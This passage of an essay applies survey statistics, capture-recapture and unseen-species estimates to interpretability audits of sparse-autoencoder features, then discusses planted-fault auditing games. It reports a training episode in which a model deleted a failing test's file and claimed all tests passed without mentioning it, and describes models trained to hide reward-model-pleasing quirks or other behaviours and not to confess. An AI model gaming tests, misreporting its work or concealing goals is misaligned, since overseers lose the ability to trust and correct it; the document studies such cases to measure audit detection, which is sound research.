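The statistician Xiao-Li Meng measures selection with a correlation instead of a ratio. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of any sample average is the product of three quantities. In an audit's terms,

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{examined}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{all}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, across all latents, between being examined and being hazardous, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$. The second factor depends only on coverage. The equation holds exactly however the reviewers chose the latents, as long as their judgements are correct.

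If the dictionary really holds 1,000 hazardous latents, the true rate is 0.001 and $\sigma_Y$ is about 0.0316. Coverage of 10% makes the second factor 3. The examined rate of 0.0002 is too low by 0.0008, so

$$\rho = \frac{-0.0008}{3 \times 0.0316} \approx -0.0084$$

A correlation this small, which most researchers would treat as zero, is enough to leave 980 hazardous latents undetected and produce an estimate of 200 when the true total is 1,000.

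The correlation of −0.0084 is small mainly because hazards are rare. A yes-or-no property that holds for one latent in a thousand can't have a strong negative correlation with being in the examined tenth. Even if reviewers had missed all 1,000 hazards, $\rho$ would be only −0.0105, so −0.0084 is four fifths of the way to the most negative value possible. At −0.0084, reviewers examined 2% of the hazardous latents and 10% of the harmless ones, which is a large difference.

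Random selection keeps the correlation much closer to zero. Its typical size is then about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.001 for a million latents. The error in the example is therefore more than eight times what chance would typically produce. Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{0.0084^2} \approx 1{,}600$$

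A random sample of about 1,600 latents would typically come as close to the true rate as these 100,000 did.

Meng applied the identity to the 2016 US presidential election, using a large online survey and the official results. The correlation between reporting a Trump vote and taking part in the survey averaged about −0.005 across the states. If all that season's polls had together reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, a correlation of that size would have made them no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The ordinary margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be tiny, and the resulting interval would almost certainly exclude the true value.

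The second factor falls slowly as coverage increases, from 3 at 10% coverage to 1 at 50% and 0.1 at 99%. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) likewise argues that a sample of 99% of a population will be nearly right even if the selection was somewhat biased, but that a sample that is merely big loses most of this protection.

Weighting can lower the correlation, but it also magnifies the effect of any remaining correlation. With the weights of 2.5 and 40 that correct for frequency, the factor multiplying the correlation rises from 3 to 5.6. The weighted estimate was 650, but the true total would be 1,000 if the remaining correlation were just −0.002.

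### Selection models

A selection model describes how being hazardous changes a latent's chance of being examined. In the simplest case, it contains the same information as a pattern-mixture model. If there are 1,000 hazardous latents, reviewers examined 20 and skipped 980, so the odds of a hazardous latent being skipped were 49 to 1. For harmless latents, the odds were about 9 to 1. The ratio of these odds is about 5.4, the same as the tipping point for $k$.

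Selection models are attractive because they can sometimes estimate this ratio, so that auditors needn't guess it. The economist James Heckman published the best-known version in 1979. Applied to an audit that scores severity on a continuous scale, it has one equation for examination and another for severity:

$$R = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \gamma_0 + \gamma_X X + \gamma_Z Z + u > 0, \qquad Y = \beta_0 + \beta_X X + e$$

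The terms $u$ and $e$ stand for everything that the auditors didn't record. If they are related, latents with unusual severity are more or less likely to be examined, even among latents with the same recorded properties. When $u$ and $e$ follow a joint normal distribution and $u$ has variance 1, the average severity among the examined latents is

$$E[Y \mid X, Z, R=1] = \beta_0 + \beta_X X + c\,\lambda$$

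where $c$ is the covariance of $u$ and $e$. The quantity $\lambda$ depends on the chance of examination: it is 0.80 for latents with a 50% chance and 0.20 for those with a 90% chance. An analyst calculates $\lambda$ for each latent, estimates $c$ from how severity varies with it, and subtracts the bias.

This works well only if $Z$, which statisticians call an instrument, changes the chance of examination without being related to severity. Without an instrument, $\lambda$ varies only with $X$, and the analyst can separate their effects only by relying on the exact shape of the normal distribution. The political scientist Michael Bailey notes that such models are known to perform poorly without an instrument.

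### Could auditors create an instrument?

The safest instrument is one that researchers assign at random. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, analyses a 2019 survey that did this with 3,573 members of an online panel. Half got political questions in the usual way, and 61% of them answered. The others could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and only 22% chose politics and answered. Because assignment was random, any difference between the two groups' answers, apart from random variation, had to come from who responded.

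Of those who answered, 77% said they were certain to vote. Ordinary weighting lowered this to 75%, and the models that used the instrument lowered it to about 57%. Surveys usually overstate turnout, so the correction was in the right direction. Bailey found little sign of selection on approval of Donald Trump in the full sample, but correcting for selection among white Midwesterners raised the estimate from 43% to 58%. A correction for the whole population can therefore miss selection in one part of it.

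In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) offered randomly chosen incentives for taking part in a survey about work. They linked the survey to government records on the whole population and found large differences between participants and nonparticipants. Their selection model produced ranges that were narrower and closer to the truth than those from other methods.

Auditors could test whether hazardous latents are harder to judge than harmless ones by varying the review effort at random. Suppose they draw two random groups of 100,000 latents and have a language model review both, using little compute per latent in the first group and much more in the second. The model judges 60% of the first group and finds 40 hazards, and judges 90% of the second and finds 90. Scaling these counts to the full groups gives about 67 hazards in the first and 100 in the second. Both groups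 were drawn at random, so they should contain about the same number, and the gap suggests that hazardous latents are harder to judge.

To get an estimate, the auditors also need to assume that being hazardous changes the odds of a judgement by the same factor under both budgets. The odds for harmless latents are 1.5 with the small budget (60 to 40) and 9 with the large one (90 to 10). If being hazardous divides both by three, they become 0.5 and 3, so the reviewer judges a third of the hazards in the first group and three quarters in the second. With 120 hazards in each group, that gives the 40 and 90 that the auditors found.

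Other explanations fit just as well. If extra computing helps more with hazardous latents than with harmless ones, each group might contain 100 hazards, of which the reviewer judged 40% in the first group and 90% in the second. If it helps less, each group might contain 200, of which the reviewer judged 20% and 45%. The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2025) describes how the statistician Sharon Lohr made this objection to Bailey's method, using three models that all fit the same data perfectly. Shiro Kuriwaki warned in the same discussion that "no leverage comes for free" with randomised instruments.

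An audit would also have too few hazards to compare, since at the same hazard rate, groups of 3,000 would contain only three or four each. Bailey had this problem with Democrats, only 7% of whom approved of Trump, and got a clearer result by counting everyone who did not strongly disapprove. Auditors could test for selection with a more common property, such as relevance to safety, but reviewers may find that property easier to recognise than a hazard.

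Auditors who can assign effort at random can also judge every latent in a random sample, which answers the question more directly. Assigning effort at random is worthwhile mainly when auditors cannot explain some latents even after a full study.

### Limiting the distance between the two groups

Selection models require auditors to say how the selection works. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, avoid this by limiting only how far the missing values may lie from the observed ones. For each possible value $c$ of the outcome, they compare the share of missing cases at or below $c$ with the share of observed cases at or below it. Their index is the largest gap, over all values of $c$ and all groups of people with the same recorded properties $x$:

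$$S = \max_{x,\,c}\ \bigl|\,P(Y \le c \mid R=1, x) - P(Y \le c \mid R=0, x)\,\bigr|$$

An index of 0 means that the data are missing at random. Allowing it to reach 1 gives the worst-case bounds. One can interpret a value $S$ in between as allowing a share $S$ of the missing cases to have any outcomes, while the rest resemble the observed cases.

Kline and Santos used the index to check economists' conclusions about schooling and pay in the United States. They studied men in their forties in the 1980, 1990 and 2000 censuses. Weekly earnings were missing for 19% of them in 1980 and 28% in 2000. Under the worst-case bounds for 1990, an extra year of schooling could have been associated with median pay anywhere from 1.5% to 16.3% higher. Limiting the index to 0.05 and using a more precise method to calculate the interval narrowed the range to between 10.2% and 11.8%.

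They then looked for the index at which each conclusion failed. The finding that schooling paid off more in 1990 than in 1980 held until the index reached 0.175, and was weakest among the lowest earners. At an index of 0.05, the data no longer supported the finding that by 2000 the benefit had begun to differ between low and high earners.

To learn which values were realistic, Kline and Santos used a 1973 survey of 15,027 men whose earnings also appeared in tax records. Men with very low or very high earnings were the least likely to give usable answers. The estimated index was 0.02, 0.17 or 0.67, depending on how much the statistical model allowed response patterns to vary between groups of men. Kline and Santos suspected the model that produced 0.67 was fitting noise. For men in their forties, the middle model gave 0.09. This is well below 0.175, which supports the finding about the 1980s,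 but above 0.05, which undermines the one about 2000. However, the evidence comes from an older survey and depends on the choice of model.

An index that suits wages is far too coarse for rare hazards. When $Y$ is 0 or 1, the index is the difference between the two rates. In the running example, the number of hazards passes 1,000 at an index of 0.0009, when about one in 1,100 unexamined latents is unlike the examined ones. An index of 0.05, a small departure in the wage study, would allow about 45,000 hazards. For rare hazards, a ratio such as $k$ is easier to judge.

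### Choosing a plausible range

A sensitivity analysis can't settle the conclusion by itself, because people still have to judge which values are plausible. Auditors who know that the tipping point is 5.4 can decide that values above 5 are implausible, and critics can decide that 6 is quite likely. Auditors can reduce this temptation by writing down the range they consider plausible, and their reasons, before they count the hazards. They can also publish the tipping point and leave the range to the reader. Kline and Santos compare this to publishing a p-value, which lets readers apply their own standard of proof.

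A random sample of the unexamined latents would give the best evidence about $k$. If 3,000 draws are all clean, the 95% upper limit on $q$ is 0.1%, five times the examined rate. The sample would therefore rule out values of $k$ above 5 at that confidence level, which is just enough for a tolerance of 1,000.

Without a random sample, auditors can compare the latents that were hard to explain with the others. In the earlier example, if the unexamined rare latents resembled the ones that were slow to explain, $k$ among rare latents would be 2.5, well above the tipping point of 1.6. Tests with planted faults could also suggest a range by showing how often an audit misses them.

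Past audits could also help, if later work revealed what they had missed. Meng proposed using the correlations from 2016 to judge how wrong the polls might be in 2020. But the correlation for Clinton's voters in the same survey was close to zero, so a figure for one type of hazard may be wrong for another, even within a single audit.

Auditors who borrow a figure from past cases should use the ratio of selection rates rather than the correlation, because the same correlation can imply very different ratios. In Meng's example of polls that reach 1% of voters, a correlation of −0.005 means that Trump's supporters were about 10% less likely to respond than other people. In the running example, the same correlation would mean that reviewers examined hazardous latents only about a third as often as harmless ones.

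Another option is to put probabilities on the possible values of $k$ and average over them. The statistician Roderick Little suggested something similar in the discussion of Bailey's work. Suppose the auditors give a 50% probability to $k = 1$, 30% to $k = 3$ and 20% to $k = 10$. The average total is

$$0.5 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 560 + 0.2 \times 1{,}820 = 632$$

This average is below the tolerance, but the auditors themselves estimate a one-in-five chance that the true total exceeds the tolerance, so they should publish that chance along with the average. The National Research Council considers averaging appropriate when reliable information about the parameter exists beforehand. Auditors rarely have such information, and the audit's records can't correct probabilities that were wrong from the start.

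### Claims that no hazard exists

These methods are of little use if the auditors found nothing and want to claim that the model contains no hazardous latent. The examined rate is then zero, and multiplying it by any $k$ still gives zero. An analyst could vary $k$ from 1 to 1,000, get a total of zero every time, and mistake this for a robust result.

Measures based on differences don't have this flaw, but a very small difference is enough to change the conclusion. One hazardous latent would refute the claim, and it corresponds to a correlation of only −0.0003. Random selection typically produces a correlation three times as large, so no reasonable range could exclude one this small. Selection models can't help either, because without any hazardous examples they can't estimate how hazard affects the chance of examination.

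Auditors who found no hazardous latents can still state the rate of hazardous latents that would change their conclusion. The total number of hazardous latents exceeds 1,000 only if more than one in 900 of the unexamined latents is hazardous, and a random sample can provide evidence against a rate that high.

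## Can the number of undiscovered features be estimated?

Random sampling and weighting both need a list of the features. An auditor can't sample a feature that no dictionary contains, and because its chance of being examined is zero, no weight can correct for its absence. Worst-case bounds fail too, because they need the total number of features, which is unknown here.

Ecologists routinely estimate the number of fish in a lake without a complete list, and software inspectors do the same for bugs in a program. Both check how often separate searches find the same items. If a second search finds mostly what the first one found, few items probably remain undiscovered, but if it finds mostly new ones, many probably remain.

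### Two searches of one program

Suppose two inspectors check a program separately. The first finds 20 bugs, the second finds 15, and 6 bugs are on both lists. The second inspector therefore found 6 of the first one's 20, or 30%. If that inspector also found 30% of all the bugs in the program, then 15 is 30% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ items found and $m$ found twice,

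$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{6} = 50$$

The inspectors found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different bugs, so they missed an estimated 21. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture, because they mark the animals in a first catch, release them and count the marked ones in a second. Small counts make the method imprecise. With 5 shared bugs instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 60 rather than 50.

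The method assumes that the inspectors search independently, so that one finding a bug doesn't make the other more likely to find it. It also assumes that every bug is equally easy to catch, and that the inspectors can tell when they have found the same one. If they overlook 2 of the 6 matches, the estimate rises from 50 to 75.

### Shared blind spots

Unequal catchability does the most damage. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the chances that the first and second searches find item $i$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. If the searches are independent for each item, the expected overlap is the sum of the products $a_i b_i$. Apart from chance, the estimate is then

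$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)/(\bar a\,\bar b)}$$

If features that are hard for one search to find are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, of which 500 are easy to find and 500 are hard. Each of two searches has a 90% chance of finding any given easy feature and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. Each search finds about 500 features, and about 410 of these are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 610. The searches have found about 590 different features between them, so the researchers would conclude that about 20 are missing, when the true number is about 410.

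Features that neither search can find don't affect any of these counts, so the estimate would still be 610 if the model had another million of them.

The covariance is zero if at least one search finds every feature with the same probability. A fishery can come close to this by casting nets at random points in the lake, but nobody knows how to search a model at random for features that have not been extracted. If one search tends to find the features that the other tends to miss, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

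### Items seen once or twice

A single search can also give an estimate if it records how often each item turned up. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes how the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years in the early 1940s trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would yield. Eriksson distinguishes this from the question of how many species exist in total. The same distinction applies in software between the bugs users will run into next year and all the bugs in the program.

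The shortest possible return trip catches one butterfly. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that this butterfly belongs to a new species. Write $f_1$ for the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ observations. Then

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

We can see why by setting aside each observation in turn and checking whether its type appears among the others. The type would have been new if it occurred just once, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ observations.

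Suppose auditors draw 1,000 activations at random, have an activation verbalizer explain each one in words, and note each explanation's main theme. They record 200 themes, 60 of which occur only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next explanation has a new theme is about 60/1,000, or 6%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm to find estimators tailored to a given sample, with a mean squared error about 80% of Good-Turing's.

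Real activations contain many features at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) shows that an estimator of the same form works for such data, but it gives the expected number of new features in the next observation rather than a probability.

To estimate how many types are missing, one also needs $f_2$, the number seen exactly twice. Suppose type $i$ turns up $\lambda_i$ times in an average sample, with counts that follow a Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of types seen zero, one and two times are

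$$E f_0 = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad E f_1 = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad E f_2 = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(E f_1)^2$ is at most $2\,E f_0\,E f_2$. Rearranging this and putting in the observed counts gives the lower bound that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984:

$$f_0 \gtrsim \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

For the auditors, this gives 3,600/40, or at least 90 unseen themes. These are at least 31% of all themes but appear in only about 6% of activations. A theme that appears only with a secret trigger counts as one of the unseen themes but adds almost nothing to the 6% Good-Turing estimate, so a low estimate is poor evidence that no such theme exists.

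*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a famous application to vocabulary, in which Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted treated Shakespeare's works as a sample of the words he knew. The works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. By Chao's formula, he knew at least 23,800 other words.

The bound equals the expected number of missing types only if all types are equally common. Otherwise it is too low, sometimes by a lot. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies such estimates to collections of music, therefore treats the resulting coverage as an upper limit, with "at least that much to discover". An auditor who uses the bound should likewise report coverage of at most 69% of themes.

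The estimate also depends on what counts as one observation. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species cluster together, so it is more realistic to treat days, rather than individual butterflies, as independent. In the worst case, all the animals live in one cave, and an expedition finds either every species or none, which makes prediction hopeless. Features cluster in documents in a similar way. If a feature fires on fifty tokens of a single document and nowhere else, an auditor who counts tokens will record it as common, even though a sample without that document would have missed it. An auditor who counts documents will include it in $f_1$, which raises the estimate of how many features are missing.

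There is also a limit to how far beyond a sample anyone can predict. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, showed that $n$ observations allow reliable predictions for a population about $\log n$ times as large. For a million observations, that factor is about 14. A trigger that occurs once in a billion activations would most likely not appear in 14 million of them, so even a perfect prediction at that range would not include it.

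### Dictionaries as the two searches

Two SAEs trained on the same model look like two searches of the same lake. If each has $n$ latents and a share $s$ of them match, the overlap is $sn$ and the estimated total is $n^2/(sn) = n/s$. Several of the seed experiments give a value for $s$. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, add a comparison between SAEs trained on different collections of text. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. All the researchers called two latents a match at a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more, although the details differ. The estimated totals are calculated here from their overlap rates:

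| Source | What differs between the SAEs | Latents in each | Share that match | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Seed | 16,384 | 75% | 22,000 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | Seed | 32,768 | 42% | 78,000 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Seed | 131,072 | 30% | 437,000 |
| Peng and colleagues, embedding models | Training text | 16,384 | 26–59% | 28,000–63,000 |

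None of these totals is a credible count of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose's own data contradict the estimated total of 78,000 for Pythia, because roughly 103,000 latents (35%) were unique to one of their nine runs. The share of latents unique to one run also seemed to level off above zero as they added runs. If that continues, the total will keep growing by thousands of latents with every new run.

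This is partly because some latents are easier to find than others. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average of 75% includes both the stable latents and the unstable tenth that almost never reappeared. With 96 runs, one can weight each latent by its chance of being found. A latent that reappears in at most one run in twenty represents at least 20 like it, most of which any single run would miss. The unstable tenth, about 1,600 latents, therefore represents at least 32,000, which raises the estimated total from 22,000 to at least 47,000.

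But there may not be 32,000 separate features to find. Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data show that the estimate can also be too high. Of the 100 true features, 20 lay in a shared plane that each run divided differently, and their latents had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. If an SAE gives the plane 20 latents, they count as 80 after weighting, and the estimated total is 160 instead of 100.

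SAEs trained with different seeds also miss some of the same features, since the training loss disfavours the same rare features in every run. Peng and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that SAEs recover the most common features first, and in their experiments SAEs trained on different collections of text found mostly features that were common in both. Changing the text makes the runs less alike, since a feature that is rare in one collection may be frequent in the other, but the SAEs would still miss a trigger that is absent from both.

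### When do two latents count as one feature?

A capture-recapture estimate of the number of features depends on the rule researchers choose for deciding whether two latents match. Ghosh and colleagues used two rules on the same pair of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. Under the looser rule, a latent had a match if its encoder and decoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, and 66.6% of latents passed. The stricter rule also required the encoder and decoder similarities to both exceed 0.7, and 2.2% passed. For dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, the estimated total number of features is about 25,000 under the looser rule and 740,000 under the stricter one.

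Dictionaries of different sizes cause further trouble, because larger ones split broad latents into several narrow ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. They found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one, which leaves 879 that did. That is more matches than the smaller dictionary has latents. Putting the numbers into the formula gives

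$$\frac{768 \times 1{,}536}{879} \approx 1{,}342$$

The estimated total is smaller than one of the two lists. Researchers can avoid this absurd result by allowing each latent only one match, but then the extra pieces of a split feature count as new discoveries and raise the estimate.

Latents can also merge. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has six latents, for three colours and three shapes. A larger dictionary has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because training favours using one latent where two would otherwise fire. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and each combination is an equally weighted sum of two of them. The cosine similarity between "blue" and "blue square" is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707. If a match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, all nine combinations have a match and the estimated total is 6 ×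 9/9 = 6. If it requires at least 0.71, none of them has a match and the formula divides by zero.

### Is there a true list?

All these estimates assume a definite number of features. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can find a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. To test whether latents can be divided, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 entries. It rebuilt the latent for Albert Einstein from entries including those for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

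The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. But given only descriptions of the entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a true list exists and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

Peng and colleagues argue the opposite. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, called a dictionary, that the features can be recovered from the sum, and that they occur in rich enough combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation with fewer than $K$ features at a time, and that any dictionary with fewer features needs at least $2K$ of them for some activations.

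A combined "blue square" latent can be useful in a real SAE, even though the theorem seems to rule out a dictionary that uses one latent where the original uses two. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, and a single latent can't exactly reproduce every mixture of blue and square if their strengths vary independently. A real SAE only has to produce a good approximation with few latents.

Peng and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't prove that a real model satisfies its assumptions, so they tested some of its consequences. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Some broad features that disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries returned in the largest ones. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at once, the broad features no longer disappeared, which suggests that splitting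 comes largely from limiting the number of active latents too tightly.

This is good evidence for a stable core of common features, at least in embedding models, but it doesn't help much in estimating the total number of features. The proof guarantees recovery only for features whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. Rare features have no such guarantee, and they account for most of the uncertainty about the total.

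The number of features can't be worked out from the model's size either. Shi and colleagues distinguish the width of a layer, which is known, from the size of the dictionary, which engineers choose, and the number of features, which nobody knows. Training larger dictionaries changes only the second. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width if only a few are active at a time. For a layer a few thousand numbers wide, that upper limit is too high to help estimate how many features there are.

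### A grader that the SAE did not show

Comparing two methods can be informative even without an estimate of the total number of features. One example is an episode from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and its solution broke another test that had been passing. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion.

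The model never wrote anything about being graded, but the verbalizer's explanations mentioned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens. Just after the deletion, they included "grading will check this" and a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. The SAE results partly matched these explanations, but showed no latent for awareness of a grader. A latent related to knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, and others suggested that the model represented the act as possibly illegal or harmful.

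Anthropic was inclined to believe the verbalizer because the theme recurred on so many tokens, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That is plausible, but the recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the explanations came from one verbalizer reading activations from one episode, and a single bias could have produced them all. The task instructions also mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so the activations may have contained the idea of grading without the model using it to decide anything. Anthropic did not test whether it affected the model's behaviour.

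The SAE might also represent the concept in a form that nobody recognised, such as a combination of several latents. Researchers could check this by giving the verbalizer the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. If the explanations still mention a grader, the SAE has kept the information. If they no longer do, the SAE has probably lost it, although the verbalizer might also work poorly on reconstructed activations. Training a larger SAE and looking for a new latent would test Anthropic's suggestion directly.

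If the verbalizer was right and the dictionary does lack the feature, at least one safety-relevant feature lay outside the sampling frame, but the episode doesn't show how many others there are. Anthropic presents it as a case study of a rare phenomenon, so it can't be used to estimate how often the two methods disagree.

Two teams could estimate that by searching the same random set of transcripts for concealed reasoning, one with the SAE and the other with the verbalizer, without seeing each other's results. Transcripts suit this better than latents because it is clear when both teams have flagged the same one. Suppose the SAE team flags 20 transcripts, the verbalizer team flags 15, both flag 6 of the same transcripts, and further checks confirm every case. The SAE team then found 6 of the verbalizer team's 15, so its detection probability for cases of that sort is about 40%. The capture-recapture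 estimate is again 50 transcripts, 21 of which neither team flagged.

The teams would have to work without seeing each other's findings. If one team looks hardest where the other has already found something, the overlap grows and the estimated number of missed cases shrinks. In the deleted-file episode, by contrast, the researchers had both kinds of evidence in front of them. Even if the teams worked separately, reasoning that leaves no recognisable trace in either instrument would not affect the estimate. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives no estimate because it divides zero by zero.

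## How often does an audit find a fault that is known to be there?

Developers most want to know what it means when an audit finds nothing. To work that out, they need the audit's detection probability, the chance that it finds a fault that is present. Researchers can measure this by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find.

Software engineers have used the method since the 1970s and call it error seeding. Suppose a colleague hides 20 bugs in a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 9 bugs that nobody planted. If natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers found three quarters of those too, so the program had about 12 natural bugs and about 3 remain. The calculation is the same as in capture-recapture, with planted bugs in place of marked fish. But the testers could calculate the rate of 15 in 20 even if they had found no natural bugs.

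In AI safety, researchers plant a fault by training a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal. They call the result a model organism and give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. This tests the whole audit and doesn't require a list of the model's features. If the auditors don't find the fault, it counts as a miss, whether its features were outside the SAE's dictionary, had misleading labels or were never reviewed.

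### What a clean audit changes

Suppose that before the audit, developers think there is a 5% chance that their model has a certain kind of fault. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have it. An audit with a detection probability of 70% finds 35 of these and passes the other 15, along with the 950 sound models. Of the 965 models that pass, 15 are faulty, or 1.6%. If the detection probability is only 20%, 990 models pass and 40 of them are faulty, or 4.0%.

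This is Bayes' rule. With $F$ for the presence of a fault and $d$ for the detection probability,

$$P(F \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{P(F)\,(1-d)}{P(F)\,(1-d) + 1 - P(F)}$$

The same clean report therefore removes about two thirds of the risk in one case and a fifth in the other, and a reader who doesn't know $d$ can't tell which case applies. The remaining risk also depends on the estimate before the audit. Developers who started with a 30% probability of a fault would still be at 11% after a clean audit with a detection probability of 70%.

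The formula assumes that auditors never flag a sound model. If they do so with probability $a$, the odds of a fault change by this factor:

$$\text{odds after a clean audit} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-a}$$

Auditors who flag a fifth of all models, whether or not they are faulty, have a detection probability of 20%, but their clean reports leave the risk of a fault unchanged at 5%. A proper test therefore needs to include some models without a fault.

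### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known planted fault comes from a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), describe how researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 quirks supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The quirks included a liking for recipes that contain chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these quirks while concealing that it was doing so. To win, auditors have to discover the motive that connects the quirks, which is to do whatever the model believes reward models will score highly.

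*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. With four attempts, the 95% interval for the detection probability runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams audited the same model, so even a hundred more teams would have shown only how auditors vary, not how faults vary.

People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent, which could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so the agents may win less often on a new model.

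Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with each model and brought out 7 of 10 different planted behaviours, although a person then had to read many transcripts to notice them. The confidence interval for that 70% rate runs from 35% to 93%, so a clean result could lower a 5% risk of a fault to between 0.4% and 3.3%. A third agent, which was told what behaviour to test for, built tests that separated models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but much of the difficulty of an audit is probably in thinking of the right fault to test for.

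### Winning without the training data

In the earlier experiments with agents, success depended heavily on access to the training data. Agents could win with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first kind of SAE works partly as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. In a real audit, there may be no incriminating document to find.

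The researchers therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on general text only and gave them to a new agent in various combinations. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. A second model graded the agent's reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated on 22 reports they graded by hand. Anthropic reports that, without training data, agents won 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found explanations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

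The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. Agents with the NLA found the motive more often but did not find significantly more quirks. So the probability that an audit detects a fault depends on whether finding a symptom counts as finding the fault.

More access did not always help either. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there. For agents with only the first-stage documents, searching worked well by itself, and the NLA did not improve their results.

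For this test, the researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular quirks but never the reward model. Anthropic placed its SAE at the same depth for the Mythos Preview audit. The best layer may differ between models and faults, but auditors who don't know the fault can't choose a layer to suit it, so 12–15% may be too high for a real audit, where they would have to guess.

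### Fifty-six faulty models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark with 14 different faults. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one hidden behaviour each, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

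The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and set that model's instructions, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it named ten candidate behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. There were 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

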